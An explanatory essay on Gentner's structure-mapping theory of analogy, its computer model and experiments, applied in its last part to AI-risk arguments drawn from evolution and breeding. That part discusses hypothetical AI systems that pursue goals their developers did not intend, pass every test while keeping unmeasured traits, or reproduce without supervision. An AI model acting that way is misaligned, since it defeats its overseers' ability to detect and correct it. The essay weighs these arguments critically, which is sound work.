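# Gentner's structure-mapping theory and how to judge analogies about AI

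## How structure-mapping theory says an analogy works

Structure-mapping theory is a theory in cognitive psychology that explains how people understand analogies. The psychologist Dedre Gentner published it in 1983, and she and others have since tested it in experiments and built it into computer programs. Its central claim is that people who hear "the atom is like the solar system" take a pattern of relations from the solar system, such as one thing circling another, and suppose that the same pattern holds in the atom. They don't carry over what the sun and planets look like. Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on analogies drawn from evolution, nuclear weapons or corporations, and Gentner's theory provides terms for analyzing those arguments.

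### Why counting shared features fails

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) starts from Amos Tversky's 1977 contrast model, which works well for ordinary similarity. The model treats each thing as a set of features. Similarity increases with the number of features two things share and decreases with the number that only one of them has.

The analogy "a battery is like a reservoir" works because both store potential energy and release it to power something. Both may also tend to be cylindrical, but nobody would defend the analogy on that ground or attack it by pointing out that their shapes differ. Relations also matter more than overall similarity in arithmetic analogies. In 3:6::2:4 ("3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4"), the second number is twice the first on each side. The analogy 3:6::200:400 is just as good, even though by most reckonings 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

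So some features matter and others don't, and Gentner needed a rule for telling them apart. Hers depends on the form of a statement. She calls the familiar domain, from which the analogy draws, the base, and the domain it is meant to explain the target. A person's knowledge of either one consists of objects and statements about them:

- An attribute is a property of one object: "the sun is yellow".
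- A relation connects two or more objects: "the planet revolves around the sun".
- A higher-order relation connects other relations: "the attraction causes the revolving".

The first two can be hard to tell apart. "Large" looks like an attribute, but it implies a comparison, since a large star and a large mouse are not the same size. Gentner counts a comparison as a relation only when both objects belong to the domain being described, so "the sun is larger than the planet" is a relation, while "the sun is large for a star" is an attribute. She also stresses that these descriptions record how a person thinks about a domain. A logician could rewrite any of them in a different form, and the theory would then give a different result.

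With objects in the base (b₁, b₂ and so on) paired with objects in the target (t₁, t₂), the listener follows three rules:

1. Discard attributes. That b₁ is yellow is no reason to think t₁ is yellow.
2. Try to preserve relations. If b₂ revolves around b₁, suppose that t₂ revolves around t₁.
3. To decide which relations to preserve, choose the ones that form a connected system, with higher-order relations tying them together.

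The theory depends mostly on its third rule, the systematicity principle. Any two domains share an endless number of relations. Gentner and the psychologist Arthur Markman later gave the example that a spider's web and a fishing net are both smaller than the Taj Mahal. A theory of analogy has to explain why people ignore relations like this one.

### The solar system and the atom

Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's model of the hydrogen atom. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. The sun's colour goes at once, under the first rule. Four relations survive:

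- there is a distance between the sun and the planet;
- the sun and the planet attract each other;
- the planet revolves around the sun;
- the sun is more massive than the planet.

These hang together, and one can see it by tampering with them. Weaken the attraction and the planet moves farther out. Make the planet the more massive of the two and the sun will revolve around the planet. Gentner writes the dependencies as equations:

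F = G mₛmₚ / R² = mₚaₚ = mₛaₛ

F is the gravitational force, G the gravitational constant, R the distance, m the mass and a the acceleration of the sun (s) or the planet (p). The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the lighter one does the circling. For the electron (e) and the nucleus (n), with electric charges q in place of masses in the force law, the equations have the same shape:

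F = −qₑqₙ / R² = mₑaₑ = mₙaₙ

The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet. "More massive than" and "hotter than" have the same form, since each compares two objects on one scale. But mass, unlike temperature, appears in the equations, so the temperatures could change without requiring any other change in the system. The analogy therefore carries "more massive than" over to the atom, but not "hotter than". The listener doesn't need to know the equations, because in Gentner's view a vague sense that force, mass and motion belong together is often enough.

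Under Gentner's systematicity principle, people prefer to carry over statements that are connected to one another rather than isolated ones. Her test case is "heat is like water", said of a warm house in cold weather. Suppose the listener knows that a vessel of water has a lid on top, and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The fact about the puncture is clearly more useful, and the principle selects it because "causes" connects several statements, whereas the lid is an isolated fact about position. Gentner rejected two simpler rules, that people carry over causal knowledge or that they carry over appropriate knowledge. The first would also select the puncture, but it would exclude good analogies that aren't about causes, such as arithmetical ones. The second would be vague, and also false, because people do understand analogies that convey something inappropriate. The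 systematicity principle depends only on the form of the knowledge. Gentner compares this to grammar, because a reader can parse "man bites dog" before deciding whether to believe it.

### Analogy and its neighbours

The same distinctions separate analogy from other comparisons. The examples are Gentner's own.

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
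| Literal similarity | Many | Many | The X12 star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system |
| Abstraction | Few | Many | The atom is a central force system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

Analogy and abstraction look alike in the table, but an analogy requires the listener to discard more. In an analogy to the solar system, the listener must ignore the sun's yellow color, while everything in the abstraction "central force system" applies. Literal similarity and analogy differ by degree, since two domains that share relations can also share few or many attributes. Mere appearance differs from the other three because the domains share few relations, so the match can be charming but explains very little.

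Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, define three further terms for what happens when two domains line up. Structural consistency requires that each object in the base correspond to at most one object in the target, and that if two relations match, the things they relate also match, in the same roles. In the analogy 1:3::3:9, for example, 1 corresponds to the second 3, and the first 3 corresponds to 9. The two 3s are identical, but they don't correspond to each other because the first is the larger number in its pair and the second is the smaller.

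A candidate inference is a statement that is true of the base, connected to the shared structure, and not yet part of what the listener knows about the target. To explain how the sun could move the planets across empty space, Johannes Kepler compared its power to light. Light thins out with distance because it spreads over a larger area, and he inferred that the sun's power weakens for the same reason. He then asked whether this power could be eclipsed, as light can, decided that it could not, and concluded that the power and light were different things. Gentner and Markman call candidate inferences "only guesses" that have to be checked separately. Rutherford's orbiting electron was also a well-matched guess, but physicists later gave up the orbits.

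Alignment also brings out differences. An alignable difference is one between two things that play the same role in the matched structures. For example, hotels are in cities and motels are on highways, so both have a location but the locations differ. A kitten has fur and a magazine doesn't, but that difference is not alignable because nothing in the magazine corresponds to the fur. When people compare two things, they mostly notice alignable differences.

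### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program. They divide analogical thinking into retrieving a base from memory, mapping it onto the target, and evaluating the result. The engine does the mapping and scores the match on its structure alone, so another program or a person has to judge whether an inference is true or useful.

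In structure-mapping theory, an analogy matches two lists of statements, one for each situation. In one example, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and heat flows along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The list for water includes the fact that the beaker's higher pressure causes the flow. It also includes the irrelevant facts that the beaker is wider than the vial and that water is a liquid with a flat top. The list for heat includes a difference in temperature, a flow, and the fact that coffee is also a liquid with a flat top, but it doesn't include what causes the heat to flow.

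The program begins with local matches, pairing any two statements that use the same relation without checking whether the pairs are compatible. "Greater than" occurs once in the heat list and twice in the water list, so the difference in temperature is paired with both the difference in pressure and the difference in diameter. Relations must be identical to match, but quantities need not be, so pressure can match temperature. The resulting matches conflict, because water corresponds to heat in the "flow" statements but to coffee in the "liquid" statements.

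Next the program sorts the local matches into structurally consistent clusters. Matching the two flows requires pairing water with heat, pipe with bar, beaker with coffee and vial with ice cube. Matching the two liquids requires pairing water with coffee instead of heat, so no cluster can contain both matches.

It then merges compatible clusters into the largest mappings it can build, starting with clusters connected by a statement in the base. "Causes" connects the pressure difference to the flow of water, so those two clusters merge. The diameter cluster can't join them because temperature is already matched with pressure. Three rival mappings remain, one built on pressure and flow, one on diameter, and one on the flat-topped liquids.

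For each mapping, the program finds statements in the base that are connected to the shared structure but have no counterpart in the target, and rewrites them with the target's objects. The first mapping yields one candidate inference, that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. If an object in the base has no counterpart, the program inserts a placeholder. Falkenhainer and colleagues compare the placeholder to the ether, which physicists postulated as a medium for light because other waves need one.

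The program applies systematicity when it scores a mapping. Each local match has some evidence of its own and passes 80% of its total down to the matches between its parts. Suppose a matched relation has a score of 0.5 and is part of a matched "causes" that also has a score of 0.5. The relation receives another 0.4, and the program's rule for combining evidence gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. Matches under a deep shared structure therefore score far higher than isolated ones, and a mapping's score is the sum of its matches' scores. These scores measure the quality of the match and are not probabilities.

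The engine again produced three mappings when it compared the solar system with the atom. The standard one scored 6.03 and included the inference that the difference in mass, together with the attraction, causes the electron to revolve. The second paired the same objects but matched the sun's greater heat with the nucleus's greater mass. It scored 4.04 because nothing else in the match depends on temperature. The third matched the sun with the electron and scored 1.87. According to the paper, a mapping based on temperature would have scored highest if the target had been a home heating system.

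Structure-mapping theory requires matched relations to be identical. In a test without this requirement, the water and heat example went from 14 local matches to 74, and one of the resulting inferences was the meaningless claim that the coffee's being liquid is greater than the ice cube's diameter.

An extended version of the program is still in use. Exhaustive merging could become unmanageable on long, loosely organised descriptions, so Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a faster method in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*. The new method starts with the highest-scoring cluster, adds whatever is consistent with it, and by default stops at three mappings. The researchers also dropped the separate rules for analogy and literal similarity, which had implied that people know what kind of comparison they are making before they make it.

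### Do goals steer the mapping?

The psychologist Keith Holyoak thought that the theory left out why people make analogies. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) summarises his pragmatic account of 1985, in which an analogy is "similarity with respect to a goal" and the goal guides the mapping. He has a point, since someone who wants to know how long a battery will last will use different parts of the comparison with a reservoir than someone who wants to explain voltage.

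Falkenhainer and colleagues replied that people also make analogies when they have no problem to solve, and sometimes notice similarities irrelevant to what they are doing. A procedure that admits only relevant matches could not produce these analogies. They added that Holyoak's account has no measure of soundness, and that without structural consistency the number of possible pairings grows explosively. In their view, goals influence which base comes to mind before the mapping and which inferences the reasoner keeps afterward.

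The two sides have since moved closer. The 2017 version of the engine has filters that let a task constrain the mapping itself, and in her 2025 article Gentner counts relevance as a criterion for judging an analogy whenever there is a goal. Gentner and Markman also concede that goals help shape how a person construes the two domains in the first place. This concession may matter most for arguments, because an arguer always has a goal and usually describes both domains.

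### Who describes the domains?

The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter criticized this stage in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992). They argued that the hard part of an analogy is seeing each situation in a way that reveals the likeness. In their view, the programmer has already done that part for the Structure-Mapping Engine by picking out the relevant facts and writing the descriptions. They also argued that adding a separate module to prepare the descriptions wouldn't help, because perception "cannot be separated from other cognitive processes even in principle". They preferred Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does aabbcc become?" and builds its description of the letters while it looks for the match. In *The computational modeling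 of analogy making* (2002), French again called for models that build their own descriptions.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, accepted that describing and mapping depend on each other but denied that this makes them inseparable. The lungs and the circulation also depend on each other, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them as distinct systems. Their evidence was PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses the structure-mapping engine as a component. Given a hot brick in cold water and no theory of heat, PHINEAS retrieves a case of liquid flowing until two pressures are equal, maps it, and infers a process like flow. To identify what the heat flows through, it infers from its general knowledge that immersion is a form of contact, adds this to the description, and maps again. Forbus and colleagues also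 pointed out that Copycat's designers had set by hand which concepts may match and how readily, the same practice that Copycat's defenders condemned.

The reply weakens the claim of inseparability, since PHINEAS makes some progress by alternating between the two processes. It is less effective against the complaint about ready-made descriptions. The engine's builders had themselves reported that one problem took 53 minutes to run, but only 34 seconds after they rewrote the description with more structure. In their 2017 paper, Forbus and colleagues call the danger "tailorability", meaning that modellers choose descriptions that produce the result they want, often without realising it. Their remedy is to use descriptions produced by other people or programs for a different purpose.

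In the example of water and heat, the programmers of the Structure-Mapping Engine wrote "flow" into the descriptions of both. Whether heat flows at all was once a real question in physics, but the programmers' wording settled it before the engine compared anything. Someone who argues from an analogy can likewise make half the match in advance by using the same verb for both domains, and people rarely correct for it.

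## Experiments on analogy, and a test for an analogy's conclusion

The Structure-Mapping Engine's output is weak evidence of how people use analogies. Psychologists have tested people directly by giving them comparisons to interpret, stories to remember and puzzles to solve. Most of these experiments measured how good a match seemed to the participants, not whether its conclusion was true.

### What people take from a comparison

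In her early experiments, Gentner had people write down what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. Judges then rated how much each answer was about relations and how much it was about attributes. *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor* (Gentner and Clement, 1988) describes this kind of study in full. Twenty college students first described cigarettes, time bombs and 30 other things one at a time, not knowing that comparisons would follow. They then interpreted the comparisons and rated each from 1 to 5 for aptness, meaning how clever, interesting and worthwhile it was. One student described a cigarette as chopped tobacco in a paper roll, with or without a filter and with or without menthol. In interpreting the comparison, the student left all of that out and wrote that the damage comes after a period in which none may show.

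The judges found more about relations than about attributes in the answers to each of the eight comparisons they scored. The students also gave higher aptness ratings to comparisons in which they had found relations, with a correlation of 0.65, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. In a second experiment, with ten students and 24 comparisons, the correlation with aptness was 0.55 for relations and −0.42 for attributes. Some of those comparisons could be interpreted through either attributes or relations. Plant stems and drinking straws, for example, are both long and cylindrical, and both draw up liquid to nourish something living. The students still wrote more about relations on these comparisons.

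The groups were small, but both showed the same pattern. The students rated how clever and interesting the comparisons were, so their ratings don't show whether the comparisons were true.

Under the systematicity principle, people should also choose among relations and prefer those that belong to a shared system. Clement and Gentner (1989), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, tested this in experiments that a journal published in 1991. They invented both domains so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In one pair, creatures called Tams live on rock and grind minerals from it with their underbellies, while robots gather data from planets with probes. Two facts about the Tams have counterparts among the robots:

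- A Tam sometimes stops using its underbelly, because it has used up the minerals in one spot and has to move. A robot sometimes shuts down its probes.
- A grown Tam's underbelly doesn't work on a new rock, because it has adapted to the old one. A robot's probes don't work on a new planet.

Half the students read that the robots shut down their probes because they have run out of data in one place, which matches the Tams. They also read that the robots can't change planets because the probes are too delicate to survive the flight, which doesn't match. Clement and Gentner reversed the matches for the other half, who read that the robots shut down their probes because their computers overheat, and can't change planets because the probes have adapted to a single planet. Taken alone, both facts about the robots matched the base equally well. They differed only in whether their causes matched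 too.

Forty-eight students worked through four such analogies. Half of them read both passages and chose the fact they would use in a debate to argue that the two domains were analogous. They picked the fact with the matching cause 76 times out of 96, and in 56 of those cases they explained that the causes were alike. The other students read only about the target and chose the fact that seemed more important. They picked the fact with the matching cause half the time, as they would have by chance.

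Twenty choices went the other way. When students gave a causal reason for one of these, they often invented a cause for the robots that resembled the Tams' cause, although the passage didn't support it. That is only a handful of answers, but the mistake is important because people who have accepted an analogy may invent facts to complete it.

Clement and Gentner then removed both facts from the passage about the target and asked 32 students to predict something new about it. Students who had read both passages predicted the fact that followed from the shared cause 53% of the time and the other fact 12% of the time. Students who had read only about the target predicted each fact 12% of the time. The evidence was less consistent when the students chose between two ready-made predictions, since the two groups then differed reliably on only two of the four analogies. Overall, people tend to draw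 the candidate inference that the systematicity principle selects. The experiment can't show whether the inferences people draw are correct, because the Tams are fictional.

### Which analogies come to mind

The students in those experiments had both domains in front of them. Outside the laboratory, someone has to think of the base first.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this step with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to use rays to destroy a tumor that can't be operated on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Fewer than 10% of the students who tried the puzzle without help solved it.

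Before giving the puzzle to 27 other students, Gick and Holyoak had them memorize three stories. In the second, a general wants to capture a fortress at the center of a country. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, but small groups can pass. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together.

Gick and Holyoak told 12 of the students that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, only three found it, and two of those three said they hadn't considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story equally well. In a further experiment without the two unrelated stories, 43% of 37 students found the solution before any hint, and 76% had found it by the end. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*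 and also found that a hint improved performance. So most people can use the analogy once they know it's relevant, but many don't think of it without a hint.

People think more readily of cases with surface similarity, meaning likeness in objects, attributes or setting rather than in relations. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, gave 30 students 32 short stories to read. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla with featherless arrows and misses. She offers him some of her feathers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any of the original stories that came to mind. They then rated each pair for soundness, meaning how well they could draw conclusions about one story from the other. The examples in the table are the counterparts of Karla's story, and the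 figures are averages over all 18 sets of stories.

| New story | What it shares with the old one | Old stories recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eagle gives a hunter feathers for a promise of safety, and he then shoots her with them | Characters and events | 78% | 2.80 |
| A country survives an attack and offers the attacker its computers, and the attacker promises peace | Events and causal plot | 44% | 4.40 |
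| A country sells a neighbor a computer for a promise of peace, and the neighbor then uses its computers to attack | Events only | 25% | 2.74 |

The students most easily recalled stories that they themselves judged to be poor analogies. The instructions for the soundness ratings warned against superficial resemblance, which may have biased the ratings in the predicted direction. Gentner and colleagues removed that warning in their next experiment and found the same overall pattern. In another experiment, students could pick out the structural matches when they only had to choose between stories, so they hadn't simply forgotten the plots.

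Other results are less clear-cut. Gentner and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh with variants of the tumor puzzle, in which surface and structural similarity contributed about equally to whether people thought of the earlier problem. They also cite work by Stephen Reed, who found that people sometimes rated a mathematics problem as more useful for solving another when the two looked alike but had different structures. Gentner and colleagues suspect that Reed's participants didn't know enough mathematics to see the structure. Many people who meet an analogy about an unfamiliar subject also know too little about it to see the structure.

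Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar raised a broader objection in 2000, that memorizing an experimenter's stories is unlike anything people do in ordinary life. As Gentner recounts in her 2025 article, they found that people produced many more analogies when writing a persuasive argument than when doing a memory task. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino answered in 2015 that those people might have been making up analogies instead of remembering them, so they used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each participant read a scenario with the same underlying pattern as a film and had to make a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't.

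Gentner concludes that spontaneous transfer is rare without surface similarity. "Rare" seems too strong for 30%, but the gap is large. The task was also close to what a writer does when looking for an analogy to persuade readers. She adds that experts are better than novices at recalling cases that share only relations.

### How analogies affect advice and memory

Surface similarity can also influence decisions. In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive neighbor threatened a small country, and they recommended what the United States should do. One version included details that recalled the Second World War but had no bearing on whether to intervene, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk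 Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more intervention, although nobody had told them to make a comparison.

In a 2002 study, Blanchette and Dunbar had participants read about a topic and then read an analogy to it. On a later test, participants tended to misremember inferences from the analogy as statements they had read about the topic itself. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on readers to check an analogy, because a person who remembers an inference as a stated fact has no reason to check it.

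### Why a good match is not proof

Gentner never presented a structural match as evidence that a conclusion is true. In a footnote to her 1983 paper, she wrote that people's acceptance of an analogy depends on whether the statements it carries over are plausible, and called this "a separate matter" from the structural analysis.

In 2025, Gentner set out two criteria for evaluating an analogy, besides its relevance to any goal the reasoner has. The interpretation and its inferences must be structurally consistent, and the inferences must not contradict what people already know about the target. Only the second criterion tests an inference against facts about the target, and it is a weak test. The less people know about the target, the less an inference can contradict, so an analogy will pass most easily where the risk of error is greatest.

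The philosopher Mary Hesse had required more of an analogy in her 1966 book on models and analogies in science. In Gentner's summary, Hesse held that a fruitful analogy has similar parts in corresponding places and causal relations connecting the parts within each domain. In her example of sound and light, loudness corresponds to brightness and pitch to color. Those resemblances alone don't justify any further conclusion about light. To justify one, a person needs to know which properties of sound depend on which others, and needs some reason to think the same dependence holds for light. Gentner notes that later accounts also allow other relations, such as spatial and quantitative ones.

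Paul Bartha, a philosopher who developed a theory of analogical arguments in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), requires the person arguing to state how, in the base, the features the two domains share are linked to the further feature that the argument carries over. A difference between base and target is called a disanalogy. The argument fails if a disanalogy is critical, meaning that it breaks this link in the target, but on this view most disanalogies are harmless. For example, soldiers have to eat and rays don't, but the general's plan doesn't depend on eating.

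### Five questions about an analogy's conclusion

These requirements can be combined into five questions, although Gentner, Hesse and Bartha do not set out the questions in this form.

A mistake that students made in one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments is a good test case. In the experiment, 45 students tried to solve the general's problem themselves before trying the tumor puzzle. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups of soldiers one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21.

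1. What exactly does the arguer infer? Here it is that rays given in separate doses will destroy the tumor and spare the healthy tissue. "Rays are like soldiers" is not yet a conclusion that anyone can check.

2. Which relations in the base produce that result? Small groups don't set off the mines, and those who arrive first can wait near the fortress until there are enough of them to attack.

3. Do the objects correspond one to one? The soldiers correspond to the rays, the fortress to the tumor, and the mined road to the healthy tissue. Nothing is wrong with the match so far.

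4. Does each needed relation hold in the target, on independent evidence? It doesn't, because rays can't wait beside a tumor for reinforcements. Gick and Holyoak point out that spreading the doses over time still leaves the rays with equal effects on the tumor and the healthy tissue. Real radiotherapists do spread treatment over weeks, because healthy tissue generally repairs itself between sessions better than tumors do. But that is a fact about tissue, and nobody could have learned it from the general.

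5. Would another base with an equal match give the opposite answer? Gick and Holyoak also tried versions of the story with different endings. After reading that the general used an unguarded road, some students suggested sending the rays down the esophagus. After reading that he dug a tunnel under the mines, some suggested an operation, although the puzzle ruled out surgery. The puzzle was the same each time, but the proposed treatment changed with the story.

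The fifth question can't show that a conclusion is false. But if two bases match the target equally well and lead to conflicting conclusions, the match gives no reason to prefer either one. We can judge only roughly whether two matches are equally good, because the quality of a match depends on how someone has described the domains.

If someone answers the fourth question with independent evidence for every needed relation in the target, they can argue from that evidence without the base, and the analogy is only a way of explaining the conclusion. Usually the evidence is incomplete. The analogy then helps people decide which relations to look for, and the base is a case in which those relations have already produced the result. That is useful when the result in the target has not happened yet.

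People can do this kind of checking. One student in Gick and Holyoak's study worked through the story of the unguarded road, matching the fortress with the tumor and the roads with the healthy tissue. She concluded that the doctor needed to find a clear path to the tumor. She then rejected the idea because a road can be left unguarded, but tissue always blocks the way to a tumor unless the tumor is on the body's surface.

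## Evolution as an analogy for AI training

People who write about AI risk have drawn two conclusions from human evolution. The first is that an AI system may not want what its developers trained it to pursue, just as humans don't want what natural selection favored. The second is that AI abilities may grow suddenly after a long period of slow change, as human abilities did, and that the methods that keep AI systems safe may fail when that happens. Both arguments use evolution as the base and AI training as the target, but they depend on different relations, so one can fail even if the other holds.

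### The argument about goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument about goals in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, or success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. It gave people a liking for sweet food and sex, which tended to produce surviving children at the time, rather than a desire to maximize fitness itself. Their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, and contraception, so they can now satisfy the same desires without taking in calories or conceiving children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error.

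They don't use Gentner's terms, so the correspondences below are a reconstruction.

| Human evolution | AI training | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Selection changes genomes, while gradient descent changes every parameter directly |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective | Developers choose the objective and can revise it |
| The genome | The weights, or the learning algorithm | Which of the two is the right match |
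| Ancestral surroundings | Training data and tasks | Developers can vary these on purpose |
| A liking for sweetness and sex | Whatever the system comes to want | How far it departs from the objective |
| A world with sucralose and contraception | Use after training | Whether modern humans are an old system in a new setting or a newly trained one |

Under structural consistency, the genome can have only one counterpart in AI training. If the genome corresponds to the weights, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, as the argument requires. But a genome contains only instructions for building a brain that can learn French or physics, whereas a network's weights contain what the network has learned. If the genome instead corresponds to the learning algorithm, natural selection corresponds to the researchers who design it, and gradient descent corresponds to the learning a brain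 does during one lifetime.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope prefers to compare AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs", because each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. If so, contraception is an example of a new system that learned from different data, rather than a trained system that misbehaves in a new setting.

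Pope's objection seriously weakens the argument, but a human lifetime isn't an especially reassuring base either. People's brains sometimes reward them for lying or cruelty, and people raised in different ways end up with different values. Genes also fix much of what a brain finds rewarding, while developers choose what to reward in AI training. The comparison with a lifetime therefore suggests that an AI system's goals depend on the details of its rewards and data, but it doesn't show what those goals will be.

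### Differences that matter to the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe several differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book. AI systems learn from human text and artificial problems instead of from life in hunter-gatherer groups. Natural selection had to fit the instructions for building a human into about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck. For each batch of text, it calculates how a small change to each of billions or trillions of parameters would affect the network's predictions.

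In their view, this difference makes friendly AI less likely. Our ancestors benefited from looking honest and friendly, and genes for actually being a good friend were a simple way to achieve that. A genome was too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so the simple solution is less necessary.

The same difference also helps the optimists. Our genes contain no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly make us want it. A language model can explain both genetic fitness and what its developers intend, so training at least has the right concept available. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can understand friendliness without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. The bottleneck therefore doesn't settle the question either way, because it doesn't show whether training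 connects the concept to the system's motives.

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a different set of objections in 2025. Developers want their systems to behave well in new situations, whereas evolution had no aim of making creatures pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test a system in many environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behavior. They can shape a single mind in detail and use interpretability tools to see part of what goes on inside it. They can also train against a desire for power, which evolution often favored.

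One answer is that the book uses evolution to support only one premise, that training leads to goals in a complicated way that nobody can yet predict. Its pessimism also depends on the premises that some unwanted goals are hard to detect, that some are hard to correct, and that some appear only after a system has reflected for a long time or built other systems. On this reading, MacAskill's list is about detection and correction, so it doesn't undermine the premise about unpredictability. That seems a reasonable defense, although many readers of a popular book won't separate the premises so carefully. It also means that evolution can't show that unwanted goals are hard to detect or correct, because no one was there to try.

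### Selective breeding as a rival base

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training and suggested animal breeding instead, since breeders deliberately choose which traits to favor. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely show those traits across the present range of human behavior. The process might still fail at abilities far beyond ours.

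*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, also discusses domestication, but in reply to a different argument. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will undergo actual natural selection as companies compete, and that this will make the systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection can resemble Darwinian natural selection to different degrees. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, copy improvements from one line of systems to another, and sometimes replace a whole design. Like breeders, they can select for docility, even in a ruthless market. But the two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

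Breeders can only select for what they notice. When they bred pugs for flat faces, they also gave them breathing problems. Natural selection has the same limitation. A tiger's orange coat hides it from prey that can't tell orange from green, so hunting didn't select against the color, even though any human can see it. An AI system could likewise pass every test and still have a trait that none of the tests measured.

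The breeding analogy also leaves out the increase in human power that made sucralose and contraception possible. Humans went from having few options to being able to remake their surroundings, and they found new ways to satisfy old desires. Dogs have never had that much power, but a superhuman AI would. Researchers would find it difficult to rehearse that situation realistically, because the AI might not believe its power was real, just as you wouldn't believe you ruled the galaxy if researchers asked what you would do as its emperor.

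Breeding is the better analogy for how developers choose an objective, while evolution more closely resembles what happens when a creature's options suddenly expand. No familiar case has both features, because breeders have never produced an animal more capable than themselves.

### Do people choose the base to suit the conclusion?

Because several bases are available, people may pick whichever one supports what they already believe. In a podcast interview, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and maul the person who raised it as an adult. A comparison to raising a golden retriever would suggest a safer outcome. Each comparison shows only that an outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Estimating a likelihood from past cases would require collecting all the relevant ones, including those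 that are reassuring.

A defender can reply that the chimpanzee analogy is meant to show only that good behavior in a young animal doesn't guarantee good behavior later. In the same interview, Cotra and her host also discussed a less frightening comparison, made by people who think of AI as a tool like Google Maps. A defender can also reply more generally that nobody can observe future systems, and even a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends relies on the assumption that the future will resemble some part of the past. An explicit analogy at least makes that assumption easy to criticize.

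These replies justify using analogies, but not treating their number as evidence. Ten alarming comparisons provide little more evidence than one if the same person chose all ten because they were alarming.

### The argument about a sudden jump

Soares calls his prediction about speed the "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI system will start to generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment (its tendency to pursue what its developers intend) will turn out to be shallow at the same moment. He mainly compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection turned apes into humans, who gained extraordinary abilities but still didn't try to maximize their genetic fitness.

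Pope argues that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. In most animals, what the brain learns is lost at death, but human culture preserved some of what people learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance more than 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

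The estimate assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as an evolutionary one, and nobody knows how to compare the two. But it has a lot of room for error, because on Pope's other assumptions, culture would keep pace with evolution even if people passed on only a billionth of what they learned.

AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run, rather than training a system for billions of steps, deleting it, and then making one small change to the design. Pope mentions one method with an inner and an outer learning process, where the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing power than the one before that reusing the old work would help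 relatively little. Pope concludes that if we understand why humans made the jump, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution gives us no reason to expect an AI jump.

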